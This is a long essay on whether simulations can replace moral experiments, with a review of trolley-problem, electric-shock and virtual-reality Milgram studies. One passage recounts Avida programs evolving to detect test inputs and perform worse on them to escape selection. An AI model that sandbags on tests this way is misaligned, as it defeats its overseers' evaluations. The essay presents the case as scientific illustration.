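Parke also uses bacteria to argue that inferences from the same experiment can depend on different kinds of similarity. In 1988 Richard Lenski's research group founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single cell and left them to evolve. After 10,000 generations, the mutation rate had risen about a hundredfold in three of the populations, and researchers inferred that the same thing might happen in closely related bacteria outside the laboratory. Cell size also increased in sudden steps. In one population, it was stable for 300 generations and then increased by more than 25% in the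 next 100. The researchers suggested that a similar process might explain sudden changes in the fossil record. The first inference depended on the biological similarity between the laboratory bacteria and the wild ones, while the second depended on whether the fossilised populations had lived under conditions similar to those in the experiment, whatever kind of organism they were.

The same study can therefore be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another, and Parke thinks we can't tell which conclusions it supports well just by asking whether it was an experiment or a simulation. If Ben breaks his promise to the real Clara, he may get excellent evidence about Clara. But if he wants to know about promises in general, she is only one case, and she may be an unusually forgiving friend.

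### Surprise

Morgan also thinks experiments can overturn a researcher's assumptions in a way that models can't. In 1948 Edward Chamberlin published a classroom experiment in which he gave students cards with prices on them and had them act as buyers and sellers. The students sold more, and at a lower average price, than economic theory predicted, and Chamberlin came to doubt that markets even tend towards the predicted equilibrium.

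Morgan says that an experiment like this can *confound* researchers by producing a result that their theory can't explain. A model can only surprise them, because its builder can in principle trace any unexpected result back to what she put into it. If Chamberlin had replaced his students with a model in which everyone traded at the equilibrium price, he would have found nothing wrong with the theory.

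Morgan adds that a real experiment can have the same defect if its rules leave the participants no freedom to behave unexpectedly. If Ben made Clara agree in advance not to be upset, he would learn very little from her politeness on Saturday.

Parke thinks that Morgan underestimates simulations, and gives an example from Avida, a computer model in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Some researchers wanted a population that could not adapt, so they ran each new mutant in a separate test and killed it if the mutation had made it fitter. The population adapted anyway. Without anyone planning it, the programs had evolved to detect the test's inputs and perform worse when they received them, which saved them from being killed.

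But Parke concedes that studies of real things are probably better at revealing hidden mechanisms at the lowest level. Barbara McClintock discovered that genes can move from one place on a chromosome to another while she was studying the patterns on maize. Biologists had believed that gene positions were fixed, and a model of maize based on that belief would have had fixed genes.

The Avida researchers learned what their own rules allowed, while McClintock learned something about maize that nobody had put there. A program could surprise Ben as Avida surprised its researchers, by showing him that Clara's family would have to cancel a hospital visit to help her move. To learn something about Clara that nobody knew, he would need a simulation that reproduced her in more detail than its builders understood.

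### What the experimenter does not need to know

Roush makes the best case for a general advantage of experiments over simulations. Roush says a fair comparison requires an experimenter and a simulator with equal skill and the same background knowledge. In 1909, Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden reported that when they fired alpha particles at gold foil, some bounced back. The particles' paths depended partly on how positive charge was distributed in the gold atoms, which physicists did not yet know. Geiger and Marsden didn't need to know, because they were using real gold atoms, which already had the right distribution. A simulator with the same knowledge would have had to make up a distribution, and the paths of her simulated particles would have depended on it.

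Roush concludes that an experiment is better than a simulation when two conditions hold. First, the answer depends on something unknown that the experimenter does not need to know to interpret the result. Second, the sample is of the same kind as the target in a way that justifies expecting them to share the unknown feature. If nothing relevant is unknown, a simulation can be just as good. For example, Parke notes that chemists know enough to calculate how swapping one atom for another in the backbone of DNA will change its bond angles, so they wouldn't learn any more by making the swap in a laboratory.

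Roush and Parke therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both think that experiments tend to be better than simulations when researchers know very little. Roush accepts that ethics may rule out the experiment, as when it would involve deliberately infecting people with a disease. But Roush still thinks the general principle is worth remembering because it encourages scientists to look for experiments that seem impossible at first. Parke worries that it encourages them to dismiss good work as "only a simulation".

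Clara's feelings can affect Ben's verdict only if he finds out about them, whereas the distribution of charge in the gold foil affected where the particles went regardless of what Geiger and Marsden thought about it. Moral experiments therefore fit Roush's argument less well than they first appear to. The experimenter often doesn't know which features matter, and the real Clara does hate asking for help whether or not Ben has noticed. But if she hides her hurt and tells him that it was no trouble, he may conclude that breaking the promise was fine. A simulation that showed him her hidden feelings might be better evidence than the real experiment.

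Roush's second condition is also harder to meet, because people vary more than gold atoms, which are alike in nearly every way that matters to physicists. Roush notes that doctors can't assume every human liver will respond to a drug in the same way, and may have to study a narrower group, such as men aged 40 to 55 with hepatitis. Ben would similarly need to know which people are like Clara in the ways that make a broken promise better or worse, which is hard if he doesn't know what those ways are.

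Roush limits the claim to specific questions about the actual world, such as "Would I wrong Clara on Saturday?", and does not apply it to simulations that explore what is merely possible. Roush's argument therefore gives Ben less reason to prefer a real case when he asks "Does a promise bind when breaking it would do slightly more good?", because that question is partly about cases that will never happen.

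### Simulations as arguments and thought experiments

Beisbart and Norton draw a different contrast between experiments and simulations. An experimenter interacts with something in the world and observes the result, whereas a simulation only works out the consequences of its assumptions. A simulation is, on their view, an argument with far too many steps to write out by hand, and any knowledge of the world it yields must already be in its assumptions. *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?* (Beisbart 2012) defends the same view. People can still learn from a simulation because they had not already worked out those consequences.

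Beisbart and Norton test this view on Monte Carlo simulations, which use random numbers and so look more like experiments. One of their examples estimates π/4 by averaging √(1 − x²) over random values of x between 0 and 1. In one series, 100 random numbers gave 0.816 and 10,000 gave 0.785, correct to three decimal places. The random numbers help with the calculation, but they add no information about the world. Giving a simulated Clara random moods and running 10,000 Saturdays would not correct a mistake about what her moods are like either.

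One might object that simulators do more than calculate what a theory implies. Roush points out that a working program also contains approximations, analogies and old pieces of code, and that simulators test it separately from the theory. Those tests are a good reason to trust some programs more than the theories behind them. But the tests have already been done, so they don't show that running the program again involves any new observation of the world.

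If simulations are arguments, it is unclear how one could have a moral conclusion. A program that contains only physical assumptions can imply that Clara will cry, but not that Ben ought to have helped her. For a moral conclusion, either the programmer must add a moral assumption or someone must judge the result. An emulated Ben could judge it, but then the program would imply only that Ben would think the act wrong, not that it is wrong. The real Ben would still have to decide whether to agree with that judgment. Real experiments have the same weakness, since he would also have to decide whether to trust his reaction to one.

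Norton has argued that thought experiments, too, are arguments, presented in a picturesque way. When Popper and Hänni concede that a perfect simulation could replace a real experiment, they cite work by Chandrasekharan, by Skaf and Imbert, by Saam and by Schulzke that discusses computer simulations in connection with thought experiments or arguments. On another view, someone who imagines a case is working with a mental model, and a computer can take over when the model has too many parts to keep track of. In ethics, the computer could calculate what happens and the person could judge it.

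This would sometimes let Ben do without validation. Nobody checks whether the five people on the trolley track would have died, because the author has stipulated that they would. Similarly, if Ben wants to know whether it is worse to let down someone who hates asking for help, he can use a simulated Clara who does, even if the real Clara asks for help all the time. He needs to validate the simulation only when he applies what he has learned to the real Clara.

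But a thought experiment's assumptions usually fit in a paragraph, so readers can see them and object to them. A program may contain thousands of assumptions, and Parke notes that in some large modelling teams no researcher may understand them all. For example, Ben might feel he had done something terrible because a programmer had made Clara's voice tremble slightly too much.

### Choosing what to include

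If nobody knows which features of a case bear on a moral question, it is hard to say what would make a simulation accurate enough to answer it. The builder has to choose which features to include, and in doing so she may seem to have assumed the moral answer.

Whether the designer of a simulation has assumed the answer to a moral question depends on what she leaves out. If she records only how much good each act does, her simulation can't show that it also matters who promised what to whom. Including the promises doesn't assume that they matter, because someone who looks at the case can still decide that they don't. She can also include every other feature that either side of a dispute thinks relevant. The simulation is then accurate enough for that dispute if more detail about any of those features would not change the learner's judgment. It may still omit a feature that neither side has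 thought of.

She assumes much more if she puts moral values into the program. She might subtract five points for a broken promise, add one for each hungry person Ben feeds, and have the program recommend whichever act scores higher. It will then recommend driving the van if Ben can feed at least six people, but only because she set the penalty at five. Morgan mentions a similar problem in economics, which Marcel Boumans calls "built-in justification". A modeller builds so much of the observed behaviour into the model that the model is bound to fit that behaviour.

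Even a program built from moral assumptions can surprise its builder. Suppose she programs simulated people never to break a promise and runs the simulation for a year, with late trains and sick children. Before long, someone will have made two promises in good faith and be unable to keep both, and she will learn that her rule is incomplete because it doesn't settle which one to break. Or the rule might require something so awful that she gives it up. In both cases she learns what her assumption implies, as Beisbart and Norton would expect. But if she likes the results, she can't count them as further evidence that the rule is right, because she programmed the people to follow it.

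A simulation built only from physical or neural detail needs no moral scores. Most philosophers accept that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If so, a simulation that reproduced every non-moral feature of a situation would include everything that could make a moral difference. The result could surprise the builder, because she would not need to know which features mattered, just as Geiger and Marsden didn't need to know how the charge in gold was distributed.

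No real simulation would include everything. If the builder modelled the signals between Clara's neurons but ignored her hormones, she would again be choosing what to leave out. But this would be a mistake about how brains work, and the builder might catch it by comparing the model with real brains, a check she cannot make on the five points. Even a perfect model of Clara's brain would leave out whatever matters outside it, such as whether Ben actually made the promise or Clara only remembers that he did.

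The builder also has to decide what to show Ben, who can't learn much from a list of eighty billion neurons. If she shows him Clara's face, he may miss what Clara is hiding, and if she adds the caption "humiliated", she has interpreted the neurons for him. Either choice could affect his verdict even if the simulation were perfect.

### What Ben would still have to measure

Ben needs no data to know that a program does not confirm a moral rule by obeying it, or that an experiment isn't good evidence about every promise just because it was real. But he can't work out by reasoning alone how often his reaction to a simulated Clara would match his reaction to the real one. The simulation's worth to him depends on that, as the worth of the philosophical literature did for the head of the foundation. To find out, someone has to compare people's reactions to simulated cases with their reactions to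 real ones.

Researchers could test a simulation without doing new wrongs on purpose. People break promises every day, for example, and researchers could compare the simulation with what happens when they do. This is much harder for acts that nobody has tried. Popper and Hänni particularly want to encourage moral experiments in new fields such as gene editing, where there are few past cases to compare a simulation with. People also have the most to learn in these fields, so simulations may be hardest to validate where they would be most useful.

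## Moral choices in imagined and real dilemmas

The simplest way to simulate a moral experiment is to imagine it. Before Ben breaks his promise, he can picture Saturday morning and ask himself what he would do and how he would feel. Psychologists and economists have tested how well this works for other dilemmas. Some studies ask one group what they would do in a situation and put another group in that situation. Others ask people about imagined dilemmas and later put the same people in a real one. Imagined choices matched real ones poorly in some of these studies and surprisingly well in others.

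### The trolley problem

Most of the studies use a version of the trolley problem. *Thought experiment 10* (Edmonds, 2025) traces it to a 1967 article about abortion by the philosopher Philippa Foot. She wanted to know whether it could be acceptable to save a mother with a procedure that kills the foetus as a side effect. In the version psychologists usually use, a bystander can pull a lever to send the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five.

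Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, think the bystander should pull the lever because one death is better than five. Deontologists think some acts are wrong even when they have the best outcome, and may object that pulling the lever kills someone who was in no danger. Psychologists therefore call pulling the lever the consequentialist or utilitarian choice, and call not pulling it the deontological choice. But people can make either choice for different reasons.

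Most people say they would pull the lever in the trolley problem. *Ends versus Means* (Bénabou, Falk and Henkel, 2022) cites a survey of 70,000 people in 42 countries in which only 19% said they would not. But if the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone off a footbridge in front of it, almost everyone refuses, according to *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012).

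FeldmanHall and colleagues also think that trolley problems are unlike most moral choices. People rarely have to kill someone to save a crowd, but they can often gain something by hurting someone else.

### Shocks for money

FeldmanHall and colleagues gave each of 20 participants £20 and introduced them to another volunteer, who was secretly working with the researchers. In each of 20 rounds, the participant could spend up to £1 to weaken an electric shock to the volunteer. Spending the full £1 prevented the shock, and spending nothing left it at its strongest. Participants had already felt a mild shock. After each choice, they watched a prerecorded video of the volunteer's hand reacting, which they believed was live. At the end, the participant could press a button to multiply the remaining money by a random number between one and ten, so someone who had spent nothing might leave with £200.

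Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said what they would do. They kept £1.53 on average, while the people with real money kept £12.52. Only 7% of those who imagined the choice said they would keep any money, but everyone in the real version kept some. The researchers also described the task to 88 people in a separate survey, and 74% predicted the opposite, that people would do less harm when the shocks and the money were real.

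The wording of the question may explain part of the gap. The written version asked people whether they would spend the £20 to stop all the shocks or keep the money, while the real version let them choose an amount in each round. The average of £1.53 and the spread of answers are almost exactly what would result if two of the 26 people said they would keep all £20 and the other 24 said they would keep nothing. Someone unwilling to keep £20 and let a stranger take every shock might still, in each of 20 rounds, keep 60p and let him take a weaker one.

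A follow-up study supports this explanation, though it changed other things as well. FeldmanHall and colleagues wrote three more imagined versions, each closer to the real one. Some people read a longer description. Others worked through all 20 rounds on a computer, knowing that the money and the shocks were imaginary. A last group also met the other volunteer and felt the sample shock. People kept more money at each step, and those in the last group kept nearly the same amount as those with real money. That group had only 15 people, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that people can imagine their own choices quite well when they are given the details.

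Details can also affect how people judge purely hypothetical dilemmas. *Trolleys, triage and Covid-19* (2022) asked the public how hospitals should ration treatment for coronavirus patients at the height of the pandemic. It reports unusually strong support for utilitarian policies, which a general change in moral attitudes during the pandemic did not explain.

Popper and Hänni think that real stakes put people under pressure to find the right answer, but in the shock experiment the real money also gave people a reason to prefer the wrong one. It would therefore be odd to conclude that they had learned that it is fine to hurt a stranger for £12.52. The people who only imagined the choice predicted behaviour poorly, but they may have seen the moral question more clearly because they had nothing to gain. Similarly, if Ben dreads carrying Clara's wardrobe down the stairs, by Saturday morning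 he may find the case for the food bank more convincing than it is.

### Five mice or one

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018), students first read ten imagined dilemmas like the trolley problem and rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one person to save several. A week or two later, 192 of them came to a laboratory one at a time and found two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the machine would give the five mice a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The students gained nothing from either choice, so self-interest does not obviously explain the results. When the timer ran out, no shock came, and another experimenter told the student that the mice had not been harmed.

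The researchers used mice because human victims would have had to consent, and the person on the side track hasn't agreed to anything.

In the laboratory, 16% of the students left the five mice to be shocked. Of another 83 students who read a description of the same situation, 34% said they would do so. The difference was statistically significant, and it went against the popular psychological theory that people refuse to sacrifice someone because of an emotional reaction, and accept the sacrifice when they think it through. Real mice should upset people more than imaginary ones, so the theory predicts more refusals in the laboratory.

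Bostyn and colleagues also found that students who had approved of the sacrifices in the ten dilemmas were more likely to say they would press the button in the imagined mouse case (odds ratio 2.14, where 1 means no relationship). But students' ratings of the dilemmas did not significantly predict who pressed it in the laboratory (odds ratio 1.35, p = .406), and a Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no relationship by a factor of about 5.6. Measures of empathy and psychopathy didn't predict the real choice either.

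However, the ratings did predict how students felt about the choice. Students who had approved of the imagined sacrifices were less uncomfortable in the laboratory, doubted their decision less and, if they pressed the button, pressed it sooner. If discomfort is a sign of a moral intuition, the researchers could learn something from the imagined dilemmas about the feedback that matters most to Popper and Hänni, even though the ratings didn't predict the choice itself.

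It is less clear how real the dilemma seemed to the students. When the researchers asked how sure they had been that no shock would come, their average answer was 55%, and only 12 said they had been completely certain. They answered after the timer had run out harmlessly, so hindsight may have made them remember more doubt than they had felt. Most had felt very uncomfortable, with an average of 5.3 on a seven-point scale, and the results were much the same when the researchers excluded the sceptics. Still, a student who thinks the mice are probably safe is not facing quite the same dilemma as one who has read that the shock will come.

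### The argument over the mice

Four groups of critics published commentaries on the mouse study, and two of its authors answered them in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (Bostyn and Roets, 2019).

The ratings significantly predicted the imagined mouse choice and not the real one, but this does not show that they predicted the imagined choice better. Evans and Brandt tested that difference directly and found that it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets accepted the point but replied that the study was too small for this test, with less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference.

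The 83 students read about the mice immediately after rating the ten dilemmas, while the other group had at least a week in between. Some of the 83 may have wanted to be consistent with the answers they had just given.

The students had rated how appropriate it was to make each sacrifice and, separately, how appropriate it was to refuse. Plunkett and Greene reanalysed the data by subtracting one rating from the other. The difference came close to predicting the real choice. Bostyn and Roets objected that subtraction loses information, because a student who thinks both options are fine gets the same score as one who thinks both are terrible. Their own analysis had already included both ratings.

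Plunkett and Greene also objected that the mouse study was based on a misunderstanding of what trolley problems are for. They think psychologists should use them mainly to study processes within people, such as those that lead someone to accept pulling a lever but refuse to push a man off a footbridge, and less to study differences between people. Bostyn and Roets thought both uses were worthwhile. Even if Plunkett and Greene are right about psychology, their point doesn't help Ben, because he wants to know what one particular person would do, and the imagined dilemmas failed to predict that.

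Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang accepted the findings, but argued that imagined dilemmas remain useful for studying how people judge others, since few people will ever have to make such a choice but everyone judges those who do. Bostyn and Roets largely agreed, though they thought such choices were more common. They said that even a white lie sets an active harm against a greater good.

In the remaining commentary, Colman, Gold and Pulford criticised the use of deception and pointed out that they had studied real trolley choices earlier. In one of their experiments, participants could divert donated meals from some children in an orphanage to others. According to Bénabou and colleagues, this work found no difference between people's behaviour and their moral judgments. Bostyn and Roets thought the comparison with their own study was limited, because withholding a meal from a child on another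 continent several weeks later differs from shocking an animal in the same room.

### Donations and bonuses

Bénabou and colleagues put human lives at stake by working with a charity that treats tuberculosis in India. A €380 donation pays to treat five patients, one of whom, on average, would otherwise have died. Participants learned that a donation would go to five patients in one Indian state unless they redirected it to another state. If they did, the researchers would triple it, which would treat 15 patients and save three lives on average. On the screen, a skull moved along a track towards three figures, and the participant could divert it towards one.

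One group made a purely hypothetical choice, while each decision in the other group had a 10% chance of taking effect. The researchers carried out the decisions of 23 participants and estimate that the donations saved 53 lives.

Real consequences made little difference to people's choices. When the donation was real, 24% declined to redirect it, compared with 21% when it was hypothetical, and the difference was not statistically significant. The study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a gap of ten percentage points, so it would probably have detected one as large as that in the mouse study.

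The participants also answered the ordinary trolley problem, a week before or after the choice about the patients. The two answers had a correlation of 0.50, which is high for this sort of research, so a person's answer to the trolley problem predicted their choice about the patients fairly well.

It gave the researchers almost no information about other moral conflicts, however. In one game, participants could trigger a €15 donation to children with cancer only by telling a lie that would cost someone else €2. In another, they had to declare anonymously that they supported the destruction of the environment. They refused to lie 39% of the time and refused to make the declaration 44% of the time. Those who had refused to redirect the tuberculosis donation were only slightly more likely to refuse to lie, and no more likely to refuse the declaration. So Ben would learn little about his promise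 by imagining a trolley dilemma. Facing a real one would help him no more, since real choices in one game also poorly predicted real choices in the others.

By contrast, real consequences drastically changed participants' behaviour when Bénabou and colleagues let them choose between triggering a donation and taking money for themselves. Together with the shock experiment, this suggests that people are worse at imagining a moral choice when one option would benefit them. The mouse study doesn't fit this pattern, because nobody stood to gain anything. The timer or the sight of the animals may explain its result, but no experiment so far has separated these from the study's other features.

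*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) examined whether imagined choices predict real ones years later. The 301 participants had answered imagined trolley problems four or five years earlier. In the new study, the tracks held bags of money, each representing another participant's $1 bonus. The decision-maker's own bonus was always safe. The number of bags on each track varied over 15 rounds, and a random draw determined which decisions counted.

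People who had always saved the greatest number in the imagined problems were 13 percentage points more likely to save as many bonuses as possible in every round. When Dickinson excluded rounds with an empty track, the difference fell to 7 points and was only marginally significant. People who had once failed to save the greater number were also more likely to fail again with the bonuses. But those who had diverted the trolley towards an equal or greater number of people were at most slightly more likely to do something similar with the bonuses.

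Any relationship between choices made more than four years apart is impressive, although losing a dollar is very different from dying. The two dilemmas may even have appealed to different tendencies in the same person. Participants who did well on a test of reflective thinking were less likely than others to be consistently utilitarian about imagined lives, but more likely to be consistently utilitarian about real dollars.

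Dickinson also calls leaving the lever alone an "immoral" omission when there are more bags on the main track. This includes the case of five bags against one, where a deontologist may think leaving it alone is right. An answer to the trolley problem is built into the label, much as a moral judgment is built into the program that subtracts five points whenever Ben breaks a promise.

### Shocks to people

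Bostyn has since worked on a replication of the mouse study, published in 2025, and on a dilemma with human victims. Dickinson describes the results of the work with mice as mixed. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025) reports the study with human victims, in which 794 participants in two experiments had to decide who would receive a real electric shock.

Bostyn describes the procedure in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, an essay for the magazine *Psyche*. Participants first answered a set of imagined dilemmas, such as whether a general should bomb a terrorist hideout beside a kindergarten. Two weeks later, each participant entered a room where three volunteers sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of the volunteers would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant walked up to the third, looked them in the eyes and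 pressed a button on their shoulder.

This time, participants' imagined answers predicted their real choices. The paper describes the relationship as moderate, while Bostyn's essay calls it very modest. Either way, predictions of what a participant would do based on their imagined answers would often have been wrong. Neither the volunteers' gender nor how close participants had to get to them made a significant difference.

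The victims had volunteered, which the researchers had used mice to avoid. But the shocks were real. After making a choice, participants watched the volunteers receive the shocks and then had to choose again. About a third switched, mainly to share the pain more equally. An earlier version of the paper, *Beyond Hypotheticals*, gives the figure as 35%.

Bostyn writes that knowing a participant's first decision told the researchers nothing about the second. This seems to conflict with the paper, because if a third switched, two thirds made the same choice twice. But both statements could be true. Suppose that 79% of participants chose to shock the single volunteer each time, and that each person's two choices were unrelated. The proportion who switched would then be

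2 × 0.79 × 0.21 ≈ 0.33

or about a third. If the participants had instead divided evenly in both rounds, unrelated choices would have differed half the time, and a switching rate of one third would mean that the first choice did help to predict the second. The switching rate alone therefore doesn't show whether Bostyn is right. One also needs to know how many people chose each option in each round.

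The participants' reasons are more relevant to moral experiments than the numbers. Some gave standard reasons, such as that it is better for one person to be in pain than two. Others thought pain is easier to bear in company, so shocking the volunteer who was sitting alone would be worse. Some did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim and preferred to leave it to fate. In the second round, many considered who had already suffered.

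Popper and Hänni would expect a real case to bring up considerations like these. The trolley problem doesn't say whether the five people on the track are comforting each other. But someone who only imagined the laboratory, with two people sitting together and one alone, might also think about whether the two were comforting each other. To show that the real situation helped people notice this, researchers would have to compare participants' reasons with those of people who imagined the same room in the same detail.

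### Whether anybody learned anything

A participant who switched in the second round had not necessarily changed her mind. She might have believed all along that people should take turns suffering, which could affect her choice only after someone had already been shocked. Another participant might have shocked the single volunteer without thinking about fairness, seen him wince, and realised that she could not do it to him again. Both pressed the button once and then left it alone, but only the second participant ran something like a moral experiment.

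These studies measure what people chose and sometimes why, but not whether the choice was right. The fact that 84% of students pressed the button is no more evidence that pressing it was right than the same result in a survey would be. The studies also don't test whether people learn more from a real dilemma than from an imagined one, a claim on which Popper and Hänni's argument depends. Comparing choices doesn't settle this, because a person can choose differently in a real dilemma without learning anything, or do exactly what she expected in the laboratory and still come away with a different view of it.

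Researchers could test this more directly by randomly assigning people to face a dilemma, imagine it in detail or do neither, and asking all of them about their moral beliefs beforehand, soon afterwards and some months later. If those who faced the dilemma changed their beliefs more, the cause could be guilt or self-justification rather than learning. The evidence of learning would be better if they could name a consideration they had missed, and if people in the other groups agreed that it mattered once they heard it.

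The experiment with the tuberculosis patients hints at an answer, although Bénabou and colleagues designed it for another purpose. They randomised the order of the two sessions, so about half the participants answered the ordinary trolley problem a week after deciding about the patients. If deciding with real lives at stake had strongly shifted people's choices in one direction, participants in the real version should have answered the trolley problem differently from those in the hypothetical version. But 25% of the first group and 26% of the second declined to pull the lever. Bénabou and colleagues take this only as a sign that the groups were already alike. It is weak evidence about learning, since half the participants answered the trolley problem first and changes in opposite directions would cancel out. Participants in the real version also made their decisions on a screen, with a one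 in ten chance that the decisions would take effect, and had not met any of the patients.

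## Moral choices toward virtual victims

The participants in the tuberculosis study never saw the patients. Virtual reality lets a researcher show participants a victim without endangering anyone, except perhaps the participants themselves. Ben could tell a computer-generated Clara that he isn't coming on Saturday and see her disappointment. He would be a real subject, and she would be a simulated affected party. How much he learned would depend on whether he reacted to her as he would to the real Clara, despite knowing that nobody was there.

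### Why people react to events they know are not happening

Mel Slater, a computer scientist who has studied virtual environments since the early 1990s, attributes such reactions to two illusions. One, place illusion, is the feeling of being in the virtual place. *Virtual reality for the rehabilitation and prevention of intimate partner violence* explains it by the way people use their bodies to perceive. To see under a real table, a person bends down and moves her head. If the same movements show her the underside of a virtual table, she tends to perceive the table as really there.

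Plausibility illusion is the feeling that the events in a virtual place are really happening. It depends largely on whether the scene responds to the person, as when a character speaks to her unprompted. According to *Moderators of Social Facilitation Effect in Virtual Reality*, plausibility illusion is harder to achieve than place illusion and easier to break, and people respond as if the situation were real only when they experience both illusions.

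A person can have these illusions without believing anything false. *A Virtual Reality Simulation of Drug Users' Everyday Life* describes plausibility as an illusion that something is happening "even though you know that it is not". Someone can back away from a virtual cliff while knowing that she is standing on a carpet. So Ben's knowledge that Clara is simulated, which threatened to spoil his experiment, might leave much of his reaction unchanged.

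### Milgram's experiment with a virtual victim

In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a stranger, whom he called the Learner, a stronger electric shock after each mistake in a memory test. The volunteers weren't told that the stranger was working with Milgram and that the shocks were fake. In one version, 65% of the 40 volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts despite the stranger's screams.

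In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (2006), Slater, Antley and colleagues used a computer-generated woman as the victim. Participants sat next to a human experimenter at a desk with a shock machine, in a room with 3D images on three walls and the floor. All 34 knew that neither the woman nor the shocks were real. Twenty-three of them could see and hear her throughout. She showed more and more discomfort, shouted that she wanted to stop, and eventually slumped forward and went silent. The other 11 saw her only during a brief introduction. After that, her answers appeared as text and she never protested.

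The 11 people in the text group all gave the full 20 shocks. Of the 23 who could see and hear the woman, 17 gave all 20, three stopped after 19, and the others stopped after 18, 16 and 9. Groups this small could easily differ by that much by chance, although the researchers had excluded one person who stopped after five shocks and another who had planned to stop early. The groups differed more clearly when asked whether they had wanted to stop, with 12 of the 23 saying yes, compared with one of the 11 in the text group. Five of those 12 knew Milgram's work well, but knowing it had no significant effect on the answers.

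The researchers also measured heart rate and skin conductance, which rises when people are aroused. Skin conductance was higher in those who could see and hear the woman, especially during the later shocks. Their average heart rate rose from 70 beats per minute before the test to 78 by the end, while the text group's rose at first and then fell back to roughly its starting level.

Slater and colleagues acknowledge that a violent film might have similar effects. They find it more telling that people hesitated when the woman stopped answering, even though the rules counted silence as a mistake and so gave them no reason to wait. Near the end, people in the text group typically took 7 seconds to declare her silence incorrect, but those who could see her took 23, and one took 78. Eight of them read the question out again, which nobody does for a character in a film.

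It is less clear what the participants were reacting to. The text group neither saw the woman nor received any protests from her, so the comparison can't show whether seeing her or receiving her protests mattered. People also tend to get stressed when someone shouts at them, even if they have done nothing wrong. But two participants emphasized the correct answer as they read it out and later admitted they had been trying to help her, which looks more like concern.

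The figure of 17 out of 23, or 74%, is hard to compare with Milgram's 65%, because the woman's protests were milder than those of Milgram's actor and the experimenter told people who asked that they could stop whenever they wanted. Participants also knew that nobody was being hurt, which gave them a good reason to continue that Milgram's volunteers lacked. Some said they could go on only by reassuring themselves of this. Their decision to press the button is therefore a poor guide to what they would do to a real person, although their discomfort may fairly indicate how they would feel.

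Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018), in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, measured concern for the victim more systematically. They had 40 male students give shocks to a virtual student, and recorded how much louder each man read the right answer than the other words. Only six asked to quit. As a control, another 20 men read the same words in the same virtual room with no victim. The right answer appeared in capital letters, which might make anyone raise his voice, and these men did read it about 4 decibels louder. The men with a victim read it about 6 or 7 decibels louder, so most of them seem to have been trying to help him avoid the shocks they were giving. The comparison is imperfect, since the researchers ran the control group later and its members were about five years older on average.

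Before the test, the researchers asked half of the 40 to write about the value of science and the other half to write about being a student. Those who wrote about science helped the victim somewhat more and hesitated longer before the last two shocks, but reported less stress. Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues suggest that helping may have relieved the stress, though they proposed this after seeing the results. If so, Ben can't tell how much he cares about Clara just from how bad he feels.

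A virtual experience may also affect what people do afterward. *An Embodied Perspective as a Victim of Sexual Harassment in Virtual Reality* reports that experiencing a harassment scene from the victim's point of view made people conform less in a later virtual scenario based on Milgram's obedience experiments. This change in behavior is closer to a moral lesson than a change in heart rate, although the later victim was also virtual.

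### Virtual trolleys

Most virtual studies of moral choice use dilemmas like the trolley problem. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers and finds that people tend to sacrifice one person to save several others more often in virtual reality than in written dilemmas.

One of the first studies, by Navarrete and colleagues in 2012, put 293 people beside a virtual trolley track. Some had to pull a lever to save five people instead of one, while others had to leave it alone. About 90% of each group saved the five, much as in earlier surveys. In 2014, Patil and colleagues gave 40 people similar dilemmas both in writing and in virtual reality, and found more sacrifices in virtual reality. The gap was larger among those who did the written version first. Those who began in virtual reality tended to stick to their choices when they later answered in writing.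 The virtual dilemmas may have changed their minds, which would make the dilemmas moral experiments of a sort, or the participants may only have wanted to be consistent.

In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) found a much bigger difference with the footbridge dilemma. Of 20 people who read about it, 20% said pushing the man was acceptable and 10% said they would do it. Another 20 people wore a headset that placed them on the bridge with a large man in front of them. A voice told them they could save the people on the track by pushing him. They had ten seconds to do it with a joystick, and 70% pushed him.

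The realism of the scene may not be the only reason for the difference. Before the dilemma, the people with headsets had practised pushing a virtual object when they heard a tone, while the people who read the dilemma had no such practice. On the bridge, the voice twice mentioned pushing, though it added that the choice was the participant's.

Terbeck and colleagues (2021), Maćkiewicz and colleagues (2023) and Liu and colleagues (2025) have since found smaller differences in the same direction. Maćkiewicz and colleagues also report two exploratory meta-analyses that support the effect. The table gives the figures from Pucci and Gagliardi's review.

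| Study | Participants | Dilemma | Saved the greater number in writing | Saved the greater number in virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navarrete and colleagues | 293 | Trolley | Similar in earlier surveys | About 90% |
| Patil and colleagues | 40 | Trolley | 76% | 95% |
| Francis and colleagues, first study | 40 | Footbridge | 20% | 70% |
| Francis and colleagues, second study | 62 | Footbridge | 10% | 63% |
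| Terbeck and colleagues | 107 | Footbridge | 31% | 43% |
| Maćkiewicz and colleagues, first study | 82 | Footbridge | 18–27% | 53–55% |
| Liu and colleagues, first study | 60 | Both | 18% | 36% |

Nobody has a good explanation for the difference. Patil and Francis and their colleagues thought that seeing the five people on the track made participants give more weight to their deaths. But when Maćkiewicz and colleagues varied how vivid those deaths were, people's choices barely changed. The evidence about emotion is contradictory. More aroused participants were less likely to make the sacrifice in Navarrete's study and more likely to make it in Patil's.

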